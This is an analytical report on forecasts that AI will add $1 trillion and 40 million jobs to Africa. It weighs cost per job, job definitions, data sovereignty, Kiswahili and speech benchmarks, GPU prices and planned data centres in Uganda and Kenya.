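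Five sectors receive 58% of the $1 trillion: $200 billion for agriculture, $140 billion for wholesale and retail, $90 billion for manufacturing, $80 billion for finance and $70 billion for health. Ten other sectors share the remaining $420 billion. Bazara Tech chose the five using a score that combined a sector's share of output, its digital readiness and its importance for the UN's development goals, according to MEXC's *Artificial Intelligence to add $1 trillion to Africa’s GDP by 2035* (2025), a news article on a cryptocurrency exchange's site. Such a score can rank sectors but doesn't measure how much more a farm or shop would produce with AI.

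Africa's 4% share of the worldwide gain is hard to justify. The continent produces less than 3% of world output, so it would have to benefit more from AI than the size of its economy suggests. Yet Africa scores only 32 out of 100 on the study's own readiness index, against 68 for the G20 countries and 46 for the rest of the world.

It is also unclear whether the baseline already includes some AI. The baseline is Africa on its "current trajectory", and the drift scenario, with a gain of $250 billion, is also a continuation of the present. If they are the same future, doing everything the study recommends would add $750 billion.

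### A check from the bottom up

Economists can also build an estimate from individual tasks. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) does this with a version of Hulten's theorem, which holds that a productivity gain in one part of an economy raises total output roughly in proportion to that part's size. The calculation multiplies the share of tasks that AI can take on (19.9%), the average gain on those tasks (175.1%) and labour's share of costs (57%), which gives about 20% more productivity over ten years.

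The first two numbers would probably be lower in Africa. The International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency, estimated in 2025 that generative AI could affect 11% of employment in low-income countries to some degree, compared with 34% in high-income countries, according to AfricaBusiness.com's *Africa’s AI Productivity Push Needs a Talent-Pipeline Strategy* (2026). The 175.1% is a projection from experiments with professional work, and it assumes that models keep improving. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the usual gain in real workplaces at 15–30%.

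| Assumptions | Work affected | Gain on that work | Labour share | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Scaling Laws* | 19.9% | 175.1% | 57% | About 20% |
| Low-income exposure, same gain | 11% | 175.1% | 57% | About 11% |
| Low-income exposure, best usual workplace gain | 11% | 30% | 57% | About 2% |
| The Bank's study | Not comparable | Not comparable | Not comparable | 24% |

The second and third rows are only a rough check, because the ILO counts jobs with some exposure, not tasks, and several African countries are richer than the low-income group. The method also omits new services, such as a diagnosis for a patient who would otherwise have seen nobody. But the table shows that quicker office work could not by itself make Africa 24% richer. Most of the gain would have to come from places like farms, markets and clinics, where there is much less evidence on how AI affects output.

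Other forecasts vary too widely to confirm or rule out the Bank's. PwC's *On the brink of fourth industrial revolution* estimates that AI could raise world output by up to 15 percentage points over a decade, with 7.7 points most likely. The Bank's best case for Africa is well above PwC's best case for the world. But *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) finds forecasts ranging from a few per cent over a decade to "explosive" growth. AI has also become much more capable since June 2025, which makes large gains more plausible and increases the number of jobs at risk.

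### The conditions and their first deadline

The $1 trillion and the 40 million jobs both come from the study's best-case scenario, which depends on progress in data, computing power, skills, trust and capital together. Africa scores lowest on computing, with 22 out of 100, and highest on data, with 45. By 2030 the continent is supposed to have, among other things, 30,000 mid-career machine-learning engineers, four working data embassies, AI laws in 20 countries and $5 billion of investment in growing companies.

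Several deadlines fall in December 2026, and the study's authors wanted the following by then:

- a start on building two data embassies
- a first close of $4 billion for an Africa AI Growth and Innovation Fund, with guarantees against the first 20% of losses
- certificates for the first 5,000 engineers
- a shared pool of computing vouchers, ideally worth about 50 million GPU hours

Progress looks slow. In November the Bank was still paying for a study of whether Sierra Leone could host a data embassy. In February the organisers of the Nairobi forum allocated 1.5 million GPU hours, which is 3% of the voucher pool. No African AI fund is known to have closed near $4 billion.

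When the Bank announced the study, one of its directors, Ousmane Fall, said that Africa's challenge was no longer what to do but "doing it on time". By that standard, the best case is already less likely than it was in 2025. Whitehead reported that the Bank issued a warning about AI investment in November, which suggests that it shares some of this concern. However, *Intelligence artificielle* (Camara 2026) shows that the $1 trillion forecast was still circulating the same week.

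### From extra output to extra jobs

The study's theory of change, the chain of steps meant to lead from investment to results, lists "35–40 million net new digital and digitally enabled jobs" as a separate result from the $1 trillion. The African Development Bank gave no jobs figure in its December press release, and the news reports that repeat the study's figure do not explain how extra output would create jobs.

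Dividing $1 trillion of extra output by 40 million jobs gives $25,000 per job. Africa has very roughly half a billion workers, who now produce about $6,000 each on average. So most of the extra output would have to come from existing workers becoming more productive, unless each new job produced several times as much as the average African job. This fits the study's subtitle, which mentions "labour efficiency" first, but it also means that the $1 trillion could arrive with far fewer than 40 million new jobs.

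The study's figure is "net", meaning that the jobs AI destroys have been subtracted, but the study does not give its expected gains and losses for Africa separately. The World Economic Forum's better-known forecast for 2030 gives both. It expects employers to create 170 million jobs worldwide and displace 92 million, a net gain of 78 million, according to *Artificial intelligence and the Gulf Cooperation Council workforce* (2025). The figure for losses shows that 92 million people may need new work. An African government planning for redundancies cannot get a comparable estimate from the study's net figure.

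### 40, 45 and 25 million

| Where | Wording |
|---|---|
| Bank's study, June 2025 | 35–40 million net new digital and digitally enabled jobs |
| Bank, February 2026 | Up to 40 million new jobs |
| Embassy of Italy and UNDP, February 2026 | Up to 45 million jobs |
| Agaba, April 2026 | About 40 million digital jobs |
| UNDP, October 2026 | 25 million jobs, to which the Initiative "can contribute" |

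The lower end of the range and the word "net" disappeared early. Balogun, in the Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay, kept the range but wrote of "new digital jobs", a narrower category than "digitally enabled" jobs. In the Bank's February release, as eTrade for all reproduced it, the target was to "create" 40 million jobs in the subtitle and to "unlock" them in the text.

Neither UNDP nor the Embassy of Italy in Nairobi explained the 45 million, which is 5 million above the top of the study's range. They may have had another estimate, or someone may have made a mistake in preparing the forum. UNDP has since replaced it with 25 million, also without explanation, but kept the $1 trillion, which came from the same study as the 40 million.

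The October wording is more careful, because a programme can "contribute to" jobs that mostly have other causes. In February the Bank had attributed all the jobs to the Initiative. The Bank's study forecasts 35–40 million jobs if all of Africa adopts AI, with private companies in some countries investing at least 1% of national output in AI every year. For a $100 billion economy that is $1 billion a year, as much as the Initiative hopes to raise for the entire continent. The Initiative's money could therefore be responsible for only a small part of such a change.

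If Africa had 40 million more digital jobs in 2035, nobody could tell from the total how many of them the Initiative had caused, or whether its sponsors had succeeded. Supporters could say that the Initiative may fairly share the goal of the wider change because it is meant to start that change. Governments often adopt national targets for things they only partly control.

The Bank's earlier Jobs for Youth in Africa strategy, which began in 2016, aimed for 25 million jobs by 2025. UNDP's October text has the same number, but UNDP does not connect the two targets, which are separate and have different deadlines.

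### When a job counts

The sponsors have not published a definition of the jobs they will count. Development agencies use several verbs to describe their effect on employment, and the same facts can give very different totals depending on the verb.

| Term | Usual meaning | A hard case |
|---|---|---|
| Created | The job would not otherwise exist | A start-up hires ten engineers from a bank, which replaces only four |
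| Unlocked | No settled meaning; often, somebody else hires after a funder removes an obstacle | A firm hires 50 people when a data centre opens, but had planned to hire 30 anyway |
| Supported | The job has some link to the programme | A shop gets a loan through an AI credit tool and keeps three staff it would have kept anyway |
| Made digital | Existing work now involves a digital tool | A farmer starts using an AI advice service |

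The start-up in the first row can truthfully report ten new jobs, but the economy has gained only four. In the second row, 20 of the 50 jobs depend on the data centre. The shop has gained no jobs, though a programme that counts "supported" jobs would record three.

The farmer is the most important case because UNDP lists spoken advice for farmers first among the Initiative's practical results. If the service tells a farmer when to plant and the harvest grows by a fifth, the farmer is better off and the country has more food, but the number of farmers has not changed. If a neighbour is paid for three weeks of work to bring in the larger harvest, the service has created about 6% of a full-time job.

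The study's wording leaves it unclear whether a farmer who uses a phone for work would count toward the 40 million jobs. "Digitally enabled" seems to include such a farmer, but "net new" should exclude anyone who was already farming. More than 200 million Africans work in agriculture. If the sponsors drop the "net new" condition, they could reach 40 million by signing up fewer than one farmer in five, without adding any jobs.

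### What $250 has bought elsewhere

Ten billion dollars works out to $250 a job for 40 million jobs, $222 for 45 million and $400 for 25 million. The $10 billion already includes the private money that the sponsors hope to attract, so co-investment cannot explain the low cost per job.

The best evidence on the cost of creating a job comes from studies that compare people or firms that received help with similar ones that did not. One of the more successful programmes was YouWiN!, a business-plan competition in Nigeria that gave 1,200 entrepreneurs an average of almost $50,000 each. The government chose many of the winners by lottery from a pool of semi-finalists, which allowed David McKenzie of the World Bank to compare winners with equally promising losers in his paper *Identifying and Spurring High-Growth Entrepreneurship* (2017). Three years later, the competition had generated 7,027 extra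 jobs at a cost of $8,538 each.

Training has usually cost more. In *How Effective Are Active Labor Market Policies in Developing Countries?* (2017), McKenzie reviewed trials of vocational courses and found that only two or three of every hundred people who got a place found work because of the training. The courses cost between $17,000 and $60,000 for each additional person in work.

| Programme | Cost per job | Jobs for $10 billion |
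|---|---|---|
| AI 10 Billion Initiative, February target | $250 | 40 million |
| AI 10 Billion Initiative, October target | $400 | 25 million |
| Nigerian business-plan competition | $8,538 | 1.2 million |
| Vocational training in developing countries | $17,000–60,000 | 170,000–590,000 |

A Ugandan programme is closer in price to the Initiative. In 2008 the government gave groups of young people in the north grants worth $382 a person to learn a trade and buy tools. Christopher Blattman, Nathan Fiala and Sebastian Martinez followed them and a comparison group in *Generating Skilled Self-Employment in Developing Countries* (2014). After four years the recipients worked 17% more hours and earned 38% more than the comparison group. After nine years the comparison group had caught up in employment and earnings, although the recipients still owned more and did more skilled work.

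About $400 can improve somebody's working life for several years, which is an excellent result for the money. But most of the recipients would have had some work without the grant. A programme could truthfully count each of them as a "supported" job even if it had created far fewer jobs. If the Initiative's 25 million jobs are like these, the October target is conceivable, but the sponsors should describe it as a target for better work.

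### Jobs at risk, and Kenya's outsourcing offices

AI can replace a worker or make the worker more useful. UNCTAD (2025), the UN's trade and development body, calls these substitution and complementing. Its example of substitution is software that checks thousands of bank transactions for signs of fraud, a job people once did by reading them one by one. Its example of complementing is software that schedules meetings and suggests email replies, giving office workers time for other things.

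Whether a gain in productivity reduces employment also depends on demand. If a new tool lets each of the 100 agents at a Nairobi call centre handle 25% more calls, the centre needs only 80 agents for the same number of calls. But if lower prices bring in 25% more calls, all 100 agents keep their jobs, and if calls rise by 50%, the centre has to hire 20 more. The *International AI Safety Report* describes both outcomes and does not say which is more likely. For Kenya, the outcome depends largely on foreign clients. A company that moved its customer service to Nairobi to save money may decide to save more by automating it.

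The ILO finds that clerical work, which is the kind of work outsourcing firms sell, is the most exposed to AI. Two research firms, Caribou and Genesis Analytics, estimated in 2025 that AI could automate about 40% of tasks in Africa's outsourcing industry by 2030, and that women's tasks were more vulnerable than men's. Because the estimate is for tasks rather than jobs, it does not mean that 40% of workers will lose their jobs, but it does make the industry a doubtful source of millions of new ones. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) likewise warns that entry-level jobs are the most susceptible and that African women face a higher risk of redundancy.

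The clearest employment figures so far come from the United States, where Stanford researchers found in August 2026 that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19% lower than it would have been had it kept pace with employment in less exposed occupations, mainly because firms had hired fewer beginners. AfricaBusiness.com rightly presents this as a warning, not a measurement of what is happening to jobs in Africa. The researchers do not claim that AI caused the whole gap, and young Americans and young Kenyans do different work. But a fall in hiring would be especially damaging in countries with many first-time job seekers.

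Data labelling shows a different problem because AI created the work. Labellers tag pictures and text so that developers can train models on them. Their jobs are digital and would count towards any target. In *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (2023), Billy Perrigo of Time reported that labellers at the outsourcing firm Sama took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour for work that included reading descriptions of violence and sexual abuse. The news site Rest of World reported that in March 2024 Remotasks, a labelling platform owned by the American company Scale AI, abruptly stopped offering work in Kenya. Remotasks treated the labellers as freelancers, so it had no Kenyan employees to dismiss.

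Those labellers would have appeared in a count of jobs created but not in a count of jobs in 2035. The sponsors would need to say how long a job must last and how much it must pay to be counted.

Most Africans are much less exposed than these office workers. About 81% of jobs on the continent are informal, meaning they fall outside tax and labour rules, according to Alayande and colleagues. In Kenya the share is 84%. A street vendor or motorcycle-taxi driver is unlikely to lose work to a chatbot in the next few years. But these workers may also gain little, because the AI strategies of Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa contain no concrete measures to bring AI into informal work. The $1 trillion in the Bank's study depends on such measures succeeding, since more than a third of it comes from farming and trade, where most work is informal.

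### Set against the number of young Africans

Even 40 million jobs would be far too few to employ all the young people who will need work. Spread over ten years, 40 million jobs would be 4 million a year, and 25 million would be 2.5 million a year. Estimates of how many jobs Africa needs differ, mostly because they measure different groups.

| Measure | People or jobs a year | Share met by 4 million | Share met by 2.5 million |
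|---|---|---|---|
| Additional jobs needed (Alayande and colleagues) | 15 million | 27% | 17% |
| Young people entering the workforce (Wheeler Institute) | Over 20 million | Under 20% | Under 13% |
| Young people reaching working age (UNDP) | Over 30 million | Under 14% | Under 9% |

UNDP's number is the highest because it counts people who reach working age, many of whom stay at school or do not look for work. The Wheeler Institute's *AI for Africa* estimates that more than 20 million people will join the workforce each year until 2050. The lowest figure is the number of additional jobs needed to keep up with a growing workforce.

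A contribution of a fifth or a quarter would still be very large. The Bank has long estimated that Africa creates only about 3 million formal jobs a year, so meeting the February target would more than double that number if all the new jobs were formal. An increase of that size would be desirable, but it is also a reason to doubt that the target can be met.

The study does not estimate how many of the jobs would be in East Africa. If they were distributed in proportion to population, the Community would get about 9 million, but the study predicts that readiness will vary widely between countries. It cites Rwanda's farming data and Kenya's data protection law and coding schools as early signs of progress. The Community's poorer and less stable members would probably get far less than their share, at least at first.

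### The optimists' reply

Optimists can object that training courses and business grants are the wrong comparison, because a digital network can help everyone who joins it, so the cost per person may fall to almost nothing as it grows. The best example is M-Pesa, Kenya's mobile-money service. Britain's aid ministry gave the phone company Vodafone about £1 million in the early 2000s to develop it. Tavneet Suri and William Jack estimated in *The Long-Run Poverty and Gender Impacts of Mobile Money* (2016) that mobile money had lifted 194,000 Kenyan households out of poverty and moved 185,000 women from farming into business or retail work, which is less than $15 of aid for each of those women.

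The evidence on fast internet is also encouraging, and it depends less on a single success. *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa* (2019), by Jonas Hjort and Jonas Poulsen, compares places in 12 African countries that were connected to undersea internet cables with places that were not, before and after the cables arrived. Employment rose considerably in the connected places, including among less educated workers, and Hjort and Poulsen found little sign that jobs had moved there from elsewhere.

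This is the strongest argument for the Initiative, because it shows that infrastructure can create jobs that no funder pays for directly. But $250 is not a reliable price, because aid paid for only the start of M-Pesa, and Vodafone and its Kenyan partner Safaricom spent far more to build it. Most ideas that get a small grant also fail, and their costs belong in the average. Fast internet reached places that had none, whereas many Africans with a smartphone can already use a free chatbot, so the Initiative's money would have to achieve more than basic access.

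Optimists also expect AI to complement more work in Africa than it replaces. Few Africans do the office tasks that AI does best, and many lack services that it could supply cheaply. Alayande and colleagues suggest using it to give credit scores to traders with no bank record, diagnose crop disease, and match lorries with cargo. UNECA, the UN's economic commission for Africa, also expects AI to create jobs in small firms if governments invest in skills, though it sees a higher risk for routine work. But skills are slow to build. Nigeria's main programme aims to train 3 million people in digital skills and has had just over 135,000 participants.

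The optimists could well be right that employment will rise but wrong about how much. The sponsors have an unusually good opportunity to find out, because the Initiative will not start everywhere at once. If they chose at random which of the equally ready districts went first, they could compare employment in the early and later districts. They would need to begin the surveys before the first projects open.

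## AI sovereignty: data, languages and computing power

AI sovereignty means that a country or region controls the data, models, computers and rules its AI depends on. East Africans have made the most progress on language data and models, because they can adapt free foreign models at modest cost. They control far less of the computing power. As of 5 December 2026, the two largest AI data centres announced for the region, in Uganda and Kenya, do not appear to have opened, and both plans rely on foreign technology.

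In resolution 9 of the text that EASTECO published, the ministers agreed to support local datasets and cloud services, models for African languages, and technical designs that keep data and AI under African ownership. Resolution 7 covers shared rules for data. The ministers did not define "local", and they referred to African rather than East African ownership, so a Kenyan start-up using a South African company's cloud would presumably satisfy them.

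Rwanda's ICT minister, Paula Ingabire, told the Kigali conference that AI sovereignty had four parts: keeping sensitive data in the region, making AI reflect local values, protecting citizens' rights and capturing the economic benefits, according to allAfrica's *Regional Collaboration Critical for Africa's AI Future*. Only the first concerns where the computers are located. Africa Renewal's *Africa pushes for data sovereignty and digital Independence* reports that participants at a UN conference in Tangier the same month put much more weight on location, using "sovereign data" to mean African data stored, processed and governed within the continent.

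### Four kinds of control

It helps to ask four separate questions about any AI system: who owns it, where it runs, whose laws apply to it, and how easily its users could change supplier. A country can own a system that runs abroad, or host one it does not own. Even if it both owns and hosts a system, it can still depend on a single foreign supplier for repairs.

The first two cases in the table are hypothetical. The third is Sunflower, a pair of language models that the Ugandan organisation Sunbird AI built from Qwen 3, an open model by the Chinese company Alibaba (Akera, Ouma and colleagues, *Sunflower*, 2025). The fourth is Senegal's national data centre. According to Georgetown University's *Huawei helping or hindering African countries secure their data sovereignty*, the government commissioned it for $18.2 million, Huawei built it and a Chinese state bank lent the money.

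| Case | Owner | Location | Law that reaches it | Changing supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiswahili model trained by Kenyans on an American company's cloud | Kenyans | Possibly abroad | Kenyan and American | Easy, if they keep copies of the model and data |
| Data centre in Uganda full of imported chips | Whoever invested | Uganda | Ugandan, plus foreign export rules on the chips | Hard, since few companies make comparable chips |
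| Sunflower | Sunbird AI | Anywhere with suitable computers | Depends on where it runs | Easy to move, costly to rebuild on another base |
| Senegal's data centre | Government | Senegal | Senegalese, plus the terms of the loan | Hard while the equipment and debt last |

The Kenyans in the first case would fail the Tangier test, but in practice they might have more freedom than the owners of the Ugandan data centre. If the cloud company raised its prices, the Kenyans could copy their model to another provider within days. The data centre's owners could not replace thousands of chips that quickly, and a foreign government could restrict sales of new ones.

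Legal control is the Kenyans' weak point. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, lets US authorities with a warrant or similar order demand data that an American company controls, wherever the company stores it. Moving the data to a Kenyan company's data centre would protect it better than moving it to an American company's data centre in Nairobi, where US authorities could still demand it.

A company that presents itself as African can still be partly foreign-owned. Raxio, which runs data centres in several African countries, has more than $380 million in committed capital, and one of its main shareholders is Roha, an American investor (Whitehead, 2026, *Raxio Data Centres Cross $380M Committed Capital*). If a bank in Kampala moved its records from Frankfurt to a local Raxio site, the data would be stored locally and the move would support local jobs, but part of Raxio's profit would still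 go abroad.

The ministers and their supporters argue for sovereignty in four steps:

- East Africa's data and the profits made from it now flow abroad.
- This harms the region.
- Local systems would keep the value at home.
- The eight countries can afford such systems if they pool their resources.

### Where the figure of 98% comes from

The usual evidence for the first step is an estimate that foreign computers process 98% of African data. Press reports on the Kigali declaration repeated this estimate. Its earliest known appearance is in *Uganda to Power Africa’s Digital Future with Sovereign AI Supercomputer* (Amonimo, 2025), an article of 19 September 2025 about the launch of Uganda's planned AI factory. The article presents the figure as fact and cites no source, and no study that produced it has been found.

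Other estimates are lower. TechAfrica News' *Today's Bulletin* (2026) puts the share of African data hosted abroad at more than 80%, citing the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank's arm for private investment, and the GSMA, the trade body of mobile operators. Forus' *The legislative surge and its limits* cites the same two organisations only for the claim that most African data is hosted abroad. Krishnan Ranganath, who runs the cloud company Unicloud Africa, gave the figure as 83% at a trade fair, according to Ekpeke, and as 85% on television, according to ITPulse. Unicloud Africa sells local hosting and would benefit from concern about data hosted abroad.

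The 98% may have started as a statistic about data centre capacity. Africa Confidential's *Data centre boom hits power shortages* (2026) puts Africa's share of the world's capacity at only 0.6%, and older estimates were often given as "less than 2%". Someone could have subtracted 2 from 100 and taken the result as the share of African data held elsewhere. That would be a mistake, because a continent that produced 1% of the world's data could process all of it with 1% of the world's capacity.

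There is also no agreed way to count African data, which is a problem for all the estimates. If a Ugandan watches an American film from a server in Nairobi, the film takes up far more storage than a year of the viewer's medical records, but a health minister would care only about the records. It is safe to say that most African data is stored abroad, but the more exact figures add little to that.

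There is even less evidence on profits. Officials in Kigali said profits flowed out of the region, and Nkurunziza reported that the fund was meant to correct an "immeasurable" imbalance. An outflow is plausible, since the largest cloud and AI companies are American or Chinese, but no one at the conference appears to have said how large it is.

### Whether foreign computing harms the region

Hosting services and data abroad has some clear harms. In May 2024, damage to two undersea cables slowed or cut off internet access in several East African countries, and services hosted in the region were easier to keep running than those hosted in Europe. Data held abroad can also come under foreign law. Ingabire worried most that East Africans would use AI that foreigners had designed for other people's problems.

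Many organisations choose to host their data abroad. *Where is Africa in the cloud?* (Raji, 2022) reports that 70% of Nigerian government agencies did so, often because of cost, reliability and storage size. If a hospital moves its records from a reliable foreign server to a local one that loses power twice a week, patients are worse off.

Whether a country should host data at home depends on the data. Godfrey Mutabazi, a Ugandan technology executive, argues in *Plan now for infrastructure to power AI* (Mutabazi, 2026) that Uganda should work out which government systems have to stay available through a cyberattack or network failure, and where to keep their backups, without trying to host everything at home. A tax register would meet this standard, unlike a shop's website.

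### Whether local systems would keep the money

The third step in the argument is weaker than it looks. Suppose a clinic pays a software company in Kampala $100 a month for an AI service, and the company pays $30 of that to a foreign cloud provider. The other $70 stays in Uganda as salaries, rent, tax and profit.

If the company moves to a local data centre that charges 85% more, it pays $55.50 and has $44.50 left. That is the current gap between African and world prices for renting a leading AI chip. The data centre has to pay for foreign chips and cooling equipment, and perhaps pay foreign investors. If 70% of its revenue goes abroad, $38.85 leaves Uganda each month, nearly $9 more than before. Uganda gains only if the data centre keeps at least 46% of its revenue in the country.

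Either lower local prices or local ownership would change the result. Mutabazi suggests that Uganda grant land, power or tax breaks only in return for apprenticeships, access for university researchers and cheap computing for start-ups. Without such terms, Mutabazi warns, the country could become a place where "foreign-owned machines process foreign owned intelligence".

The example also suggests that East Africans can keep more of the value by owning the software than by owning the building. Their best opportunity to do this is in language technology, where foreign companies have the least advantage.

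### How well AI handles Kiswahili

The best current models perform well in Kiswahili, but they still do some tasks much worse in it than in English. Researchers measure this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. AfroBench, one of the broadest, covers 64 African languages and 15 tasks. According to *AfriqueLLM* (2026), a shorter version called AfroBench-Lite has seven tasks: mathematics, general knowledge, logical inference, reading comprehension, translation, recognising what a user wants, and sorting texts by topic.

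The most recent test, *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), appeared in November. It has 135 Kiswahili questions on the foundations of early literacy, which an AI tutor would need to know to help children learn to read. Of the 121 models tested, more than half scored at least 80%. Grok-4.3 scored 91%, and several models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic did as well or better. OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 Mini scored 80%, but a version listed as "medium", which probably refers to how long it reasons before answering, scored at least 91%.

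Models do worse when they have to judge whether a claim is true. *AfrIFact* (2026) gave GPT-5.2 claims about culture and news, along with relevant evidence.

| Test | Task | Model | Kiswahili score | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark | Foundations of literacy | Grok-4.3 | 91% | GPT-5.4 Mini, 80% |
| AfrIFact | Checking claims with evidence | GPT-5.2 | 71–73% | English, 98–99% |
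| AfriMGSM | Mathematical word problems | Fikiria, 14 billion parameters | 79% | GPT-4o, 68% |

Kiswahili scored about 26 points below English in AfrIFact, and giving GPT-5.2 the evidence hardly helped in Kiswahili. Kiswahili also had the lowest score of the ten African languages in this part of the test, even below Wolof and Twi, which have far fewer speakers. The Kiswahili claims may have been harder. On AfroBench-Lite, however, Kiswahili consistently comes first among the African languages, according to the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026), though English is ahead of the African average for every model. Translation into African languages was especially difficult.

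Benchmarks with short answers also miss problems that users notice. Kenya's AI safety institute examined Kiswahili answers for *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), a joint test by several countries. It found that many answers mixed Kiswahili with English and that some models had misinterpreted the question. Newer models probably have fewer of these problems.

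### Smaller languages and speech

Public datasets and language models cover Kiswahili much better than most other African languages. *The State of Large Language Models for African Languages* (2025) found 23 public datasets that together covered 42 of the more than 2,000 languages spoken in Africa. Of ten older language models in the survey, eight supported Kiswahili and nine Somali, but only five supported Kinyarwanda, Luganda or Luo.

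Speech matters more than text for many users, including the farmers to whom UNDP hopes to offer spoken advice. Researchers usually measure speech recognition by its word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. The rate can exceed 100% if a model adds many words. *WAXAL* (2026) reports a rate of 103% for OpenAI's Whisper on one set of Luganda recordings.

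Fine-tuning (training an existing model further on local examples) usually helps a great deal. The Luganda and Acholi figures in the table come from *WAXAL*. The Kenyan figures come from *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026), which gives only results after fine-tuning. The recordings differ, so the table does not show which language is hardest.

| Language | Model | Error rate before | Error rate after |
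|---|---|---|---|
| Luganda | Google's Gemma 3n | 93% | 30% |
| Acholi | Google's Gemma 3n | 97% | 46% |
| Dholuo | Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 | Not given | 34% |
| Kikuyu | Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 | Not given | 43% |
| Kalenjin | Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 | Not given | 69% |

An error rate of 30% is still too high for a nurse to rely on a transcript. But the model got only about 8% of characters wrong in Kikuyu, so many of its word errors must be small, such as a wrong letter or a misplaced space. Fine-tuning can also make a model less accurate. On one set of Luganda recordings, it raised the error rate of Meta's speech model from 38% to 46%.

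The shortage of speech recordings is easier to fix than the shortage of chips. *How Architecture, Typology, and Adaptation Strategies Shape ASR for Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) used collections with 968 hours of Kikuyu, 513 of Dholuo and 387 of Kalenjin, each more than its 280 hours of Kiswahili. Collecting speech requires organisation and money to pay speakers and transcribers, but not a data centre. Quality is a separate concern, and panellists in Kigali said that a Kinyarwanda dataset by the Rwandan company Digital Umuganda lacked standardisation and that there were no dedicated laboratories to test models built with it.

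### What African-built models have achieved

Developers in the region have mostly adapted foreign open models instead of training their own from scratch. One example is Sunflower, which has versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Akera and colleagues report that it understood most of Uganda's languages better than any other model at the time. They argue that large companies add the most widely spoken languages first, which leaves gaps in every country, and that covering one region thoroughly is more efficient.

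Further training can produce large gains in Kiswahili too. *Show Your Work in Swahili* (2026) started with a version of Qwen already adapted to African languages and rewarded it for solving mathematical problems in Kiswahili. Its score on AfriMGSM, a test of 250 problems, rose from 27% to 79.2%. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 68% under the same conditions, but it lost points under the strict marking for putting extra symbols around its answers. In an earlier study that chose the best instructions for each model, GPT-4o scored 78.8%, just one problem fewer than the retrained Qwen.

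GPT-4o also dates from 2024, so beating it is weak evidence that a small model can compete with today's leading ones. The stronger case for small models is that a university can run a model of this size on one or two chips, keep patients' data in the building and correct the model when it makes mistakes. Alibaba cannot take back the copy of Qwen that Sunbird AI has, whatever it decides about future versions. But East Africans would depend on Alibaba or another foreign company for a better base model, since training one takes far more computing power than they have.

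### What 1.5 million GPU hours can buy

The Nairobi forum's organisers allocated 1.5 million GPU hours to 130 innovators, according to the Embassy of Italy in Nairobi. That equals about 171 GPUs running nonstop for a year. Each innovator would get 11,538 hours on average, or about 1.3 GPUs for a year.

A small team can often fine-tune an existing model in 576 chip-hours, which is eight chips running for three days, so each innovator could do this about 20 times. Training a model from scratch takes far more computing time. Meta reported in 2024 that its smallest Llama 3.1 model, with 8 billion parameters, took 1.46 million chip-hours to train. All 130 innovators together could have done that once. The largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.8 million chip-hours.

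Renting this much computing in Africa is expensive. In May 2026, an hour on an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, cost about $13.55 in Africa and $7.32 on average worldwide, according to a price-tracking firm cited in allAfrica's *Africa's AI Future Hinges On Smaller, Local Data Centres* (2026).

| | World average price | African price |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | $7.32 | $13.55 |
| One innovator's share (11,538 hours) | $84,500 | $156,300 |
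| All 1.5 million hours | $11.0 million | $20.3 million |

The organisers may have paid much less, since large buyers get discounts and the hours may be on older chips. The Italian embassy credits UNDP's AI Hub with $3 million of computing. If that covers the same hours, it works out at about $2 an hour.

Sarah Rees, who runs the price-tracking firm, blames the African price on limited supply and high energy costs. Limited supply must be the larger cause. Even at a very high 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, a chip that draws 1.2 kilowatts would use 36 cents of electricity an hour. Doubling that for cooling and other equipment would still account for little of the $6.23 difference. More data centres competing for customers would probably lower prices more than cheaper power would.

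The Nairobi allocation is also an example of the first hard case, in which Africans build models on foreign companies' clouds. A minister who insisted on local hosting would have had to turn down the allocation.

### Uganda's AI factory

The best-known attempt to bring large-scale computing to the region is the Aeonian Project, which a private company, Synectics Technologies, is developing beside the Karuma hydropower plant on the Nile in Uganda. Its partners include Nvidia and the French equipment maker Schneider Electric. Synectics calls the planned supercomputer, USIO, "sovereign", but the Ugandan state would apparently be a host and customer, not the owner.

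According to Amonimo, the full site would use 100 megawatts (MW), a sixth of Karuma's 600 MW. The supercomputer would take 10 MW and each of the six modules 15 MW. The first module and the supercomputer were due to start in late 2026, and the rest in 2027. The Standard's *Africa launches first AI data centre* reports that an AI training centre on the site would follow a build-operate-transfer model, in which a private developer runs a facility before handing it over.

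Even the first stage, at 10 MW, could run about 5,000 chips, assuming roughly 2 kilowatts per chip including the rest of the equipment. That would provide about 44 million GPU hours a year, which is 29 times the Nairobi allocation and close to the 50 million hours that the African Development Bank's study recommended for the whole continent.

The cost is less clear. Amonimo gives $720 million, while CGTN (2026) gives $1.2 billion. Neither sum would buy enough of the latest chips to use 100 MW. In August 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the cost of a large AI data centre at $50–60 billion per 1,000 MW, which would be at least $5 billion for Karuma. Both sums make sense if they cover only the supercomputer and the buildings, while customers bring their own machines for the other 90 MW. The plans include renting out space in this way.

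According to CGTN, the developers still expected in January 2026 to start operating that year. As of 5 December, there is no report that they have. Mutabazi's October survey of Uganda's computing covered the government's existing data centre, which hosts more than 300 applications for 100 public bodies, and plans for a new one in Entebbe, but did not mention Karuma. Mutabazi concluded that Uganda still had no national plan for computing.

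### Kenya's stalled project and other sites

Kenya's experience shows how a lack of electricity can hold up a data centre. In May 2024 President Ruto announced that Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 would build a $1 billion data centre powered by geothermal energy at Olkaria. It was supposed to open in May 2026, but that spring Ruto said Kenya would have to "shut off power for half the country" to run it, according to Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* (2026).

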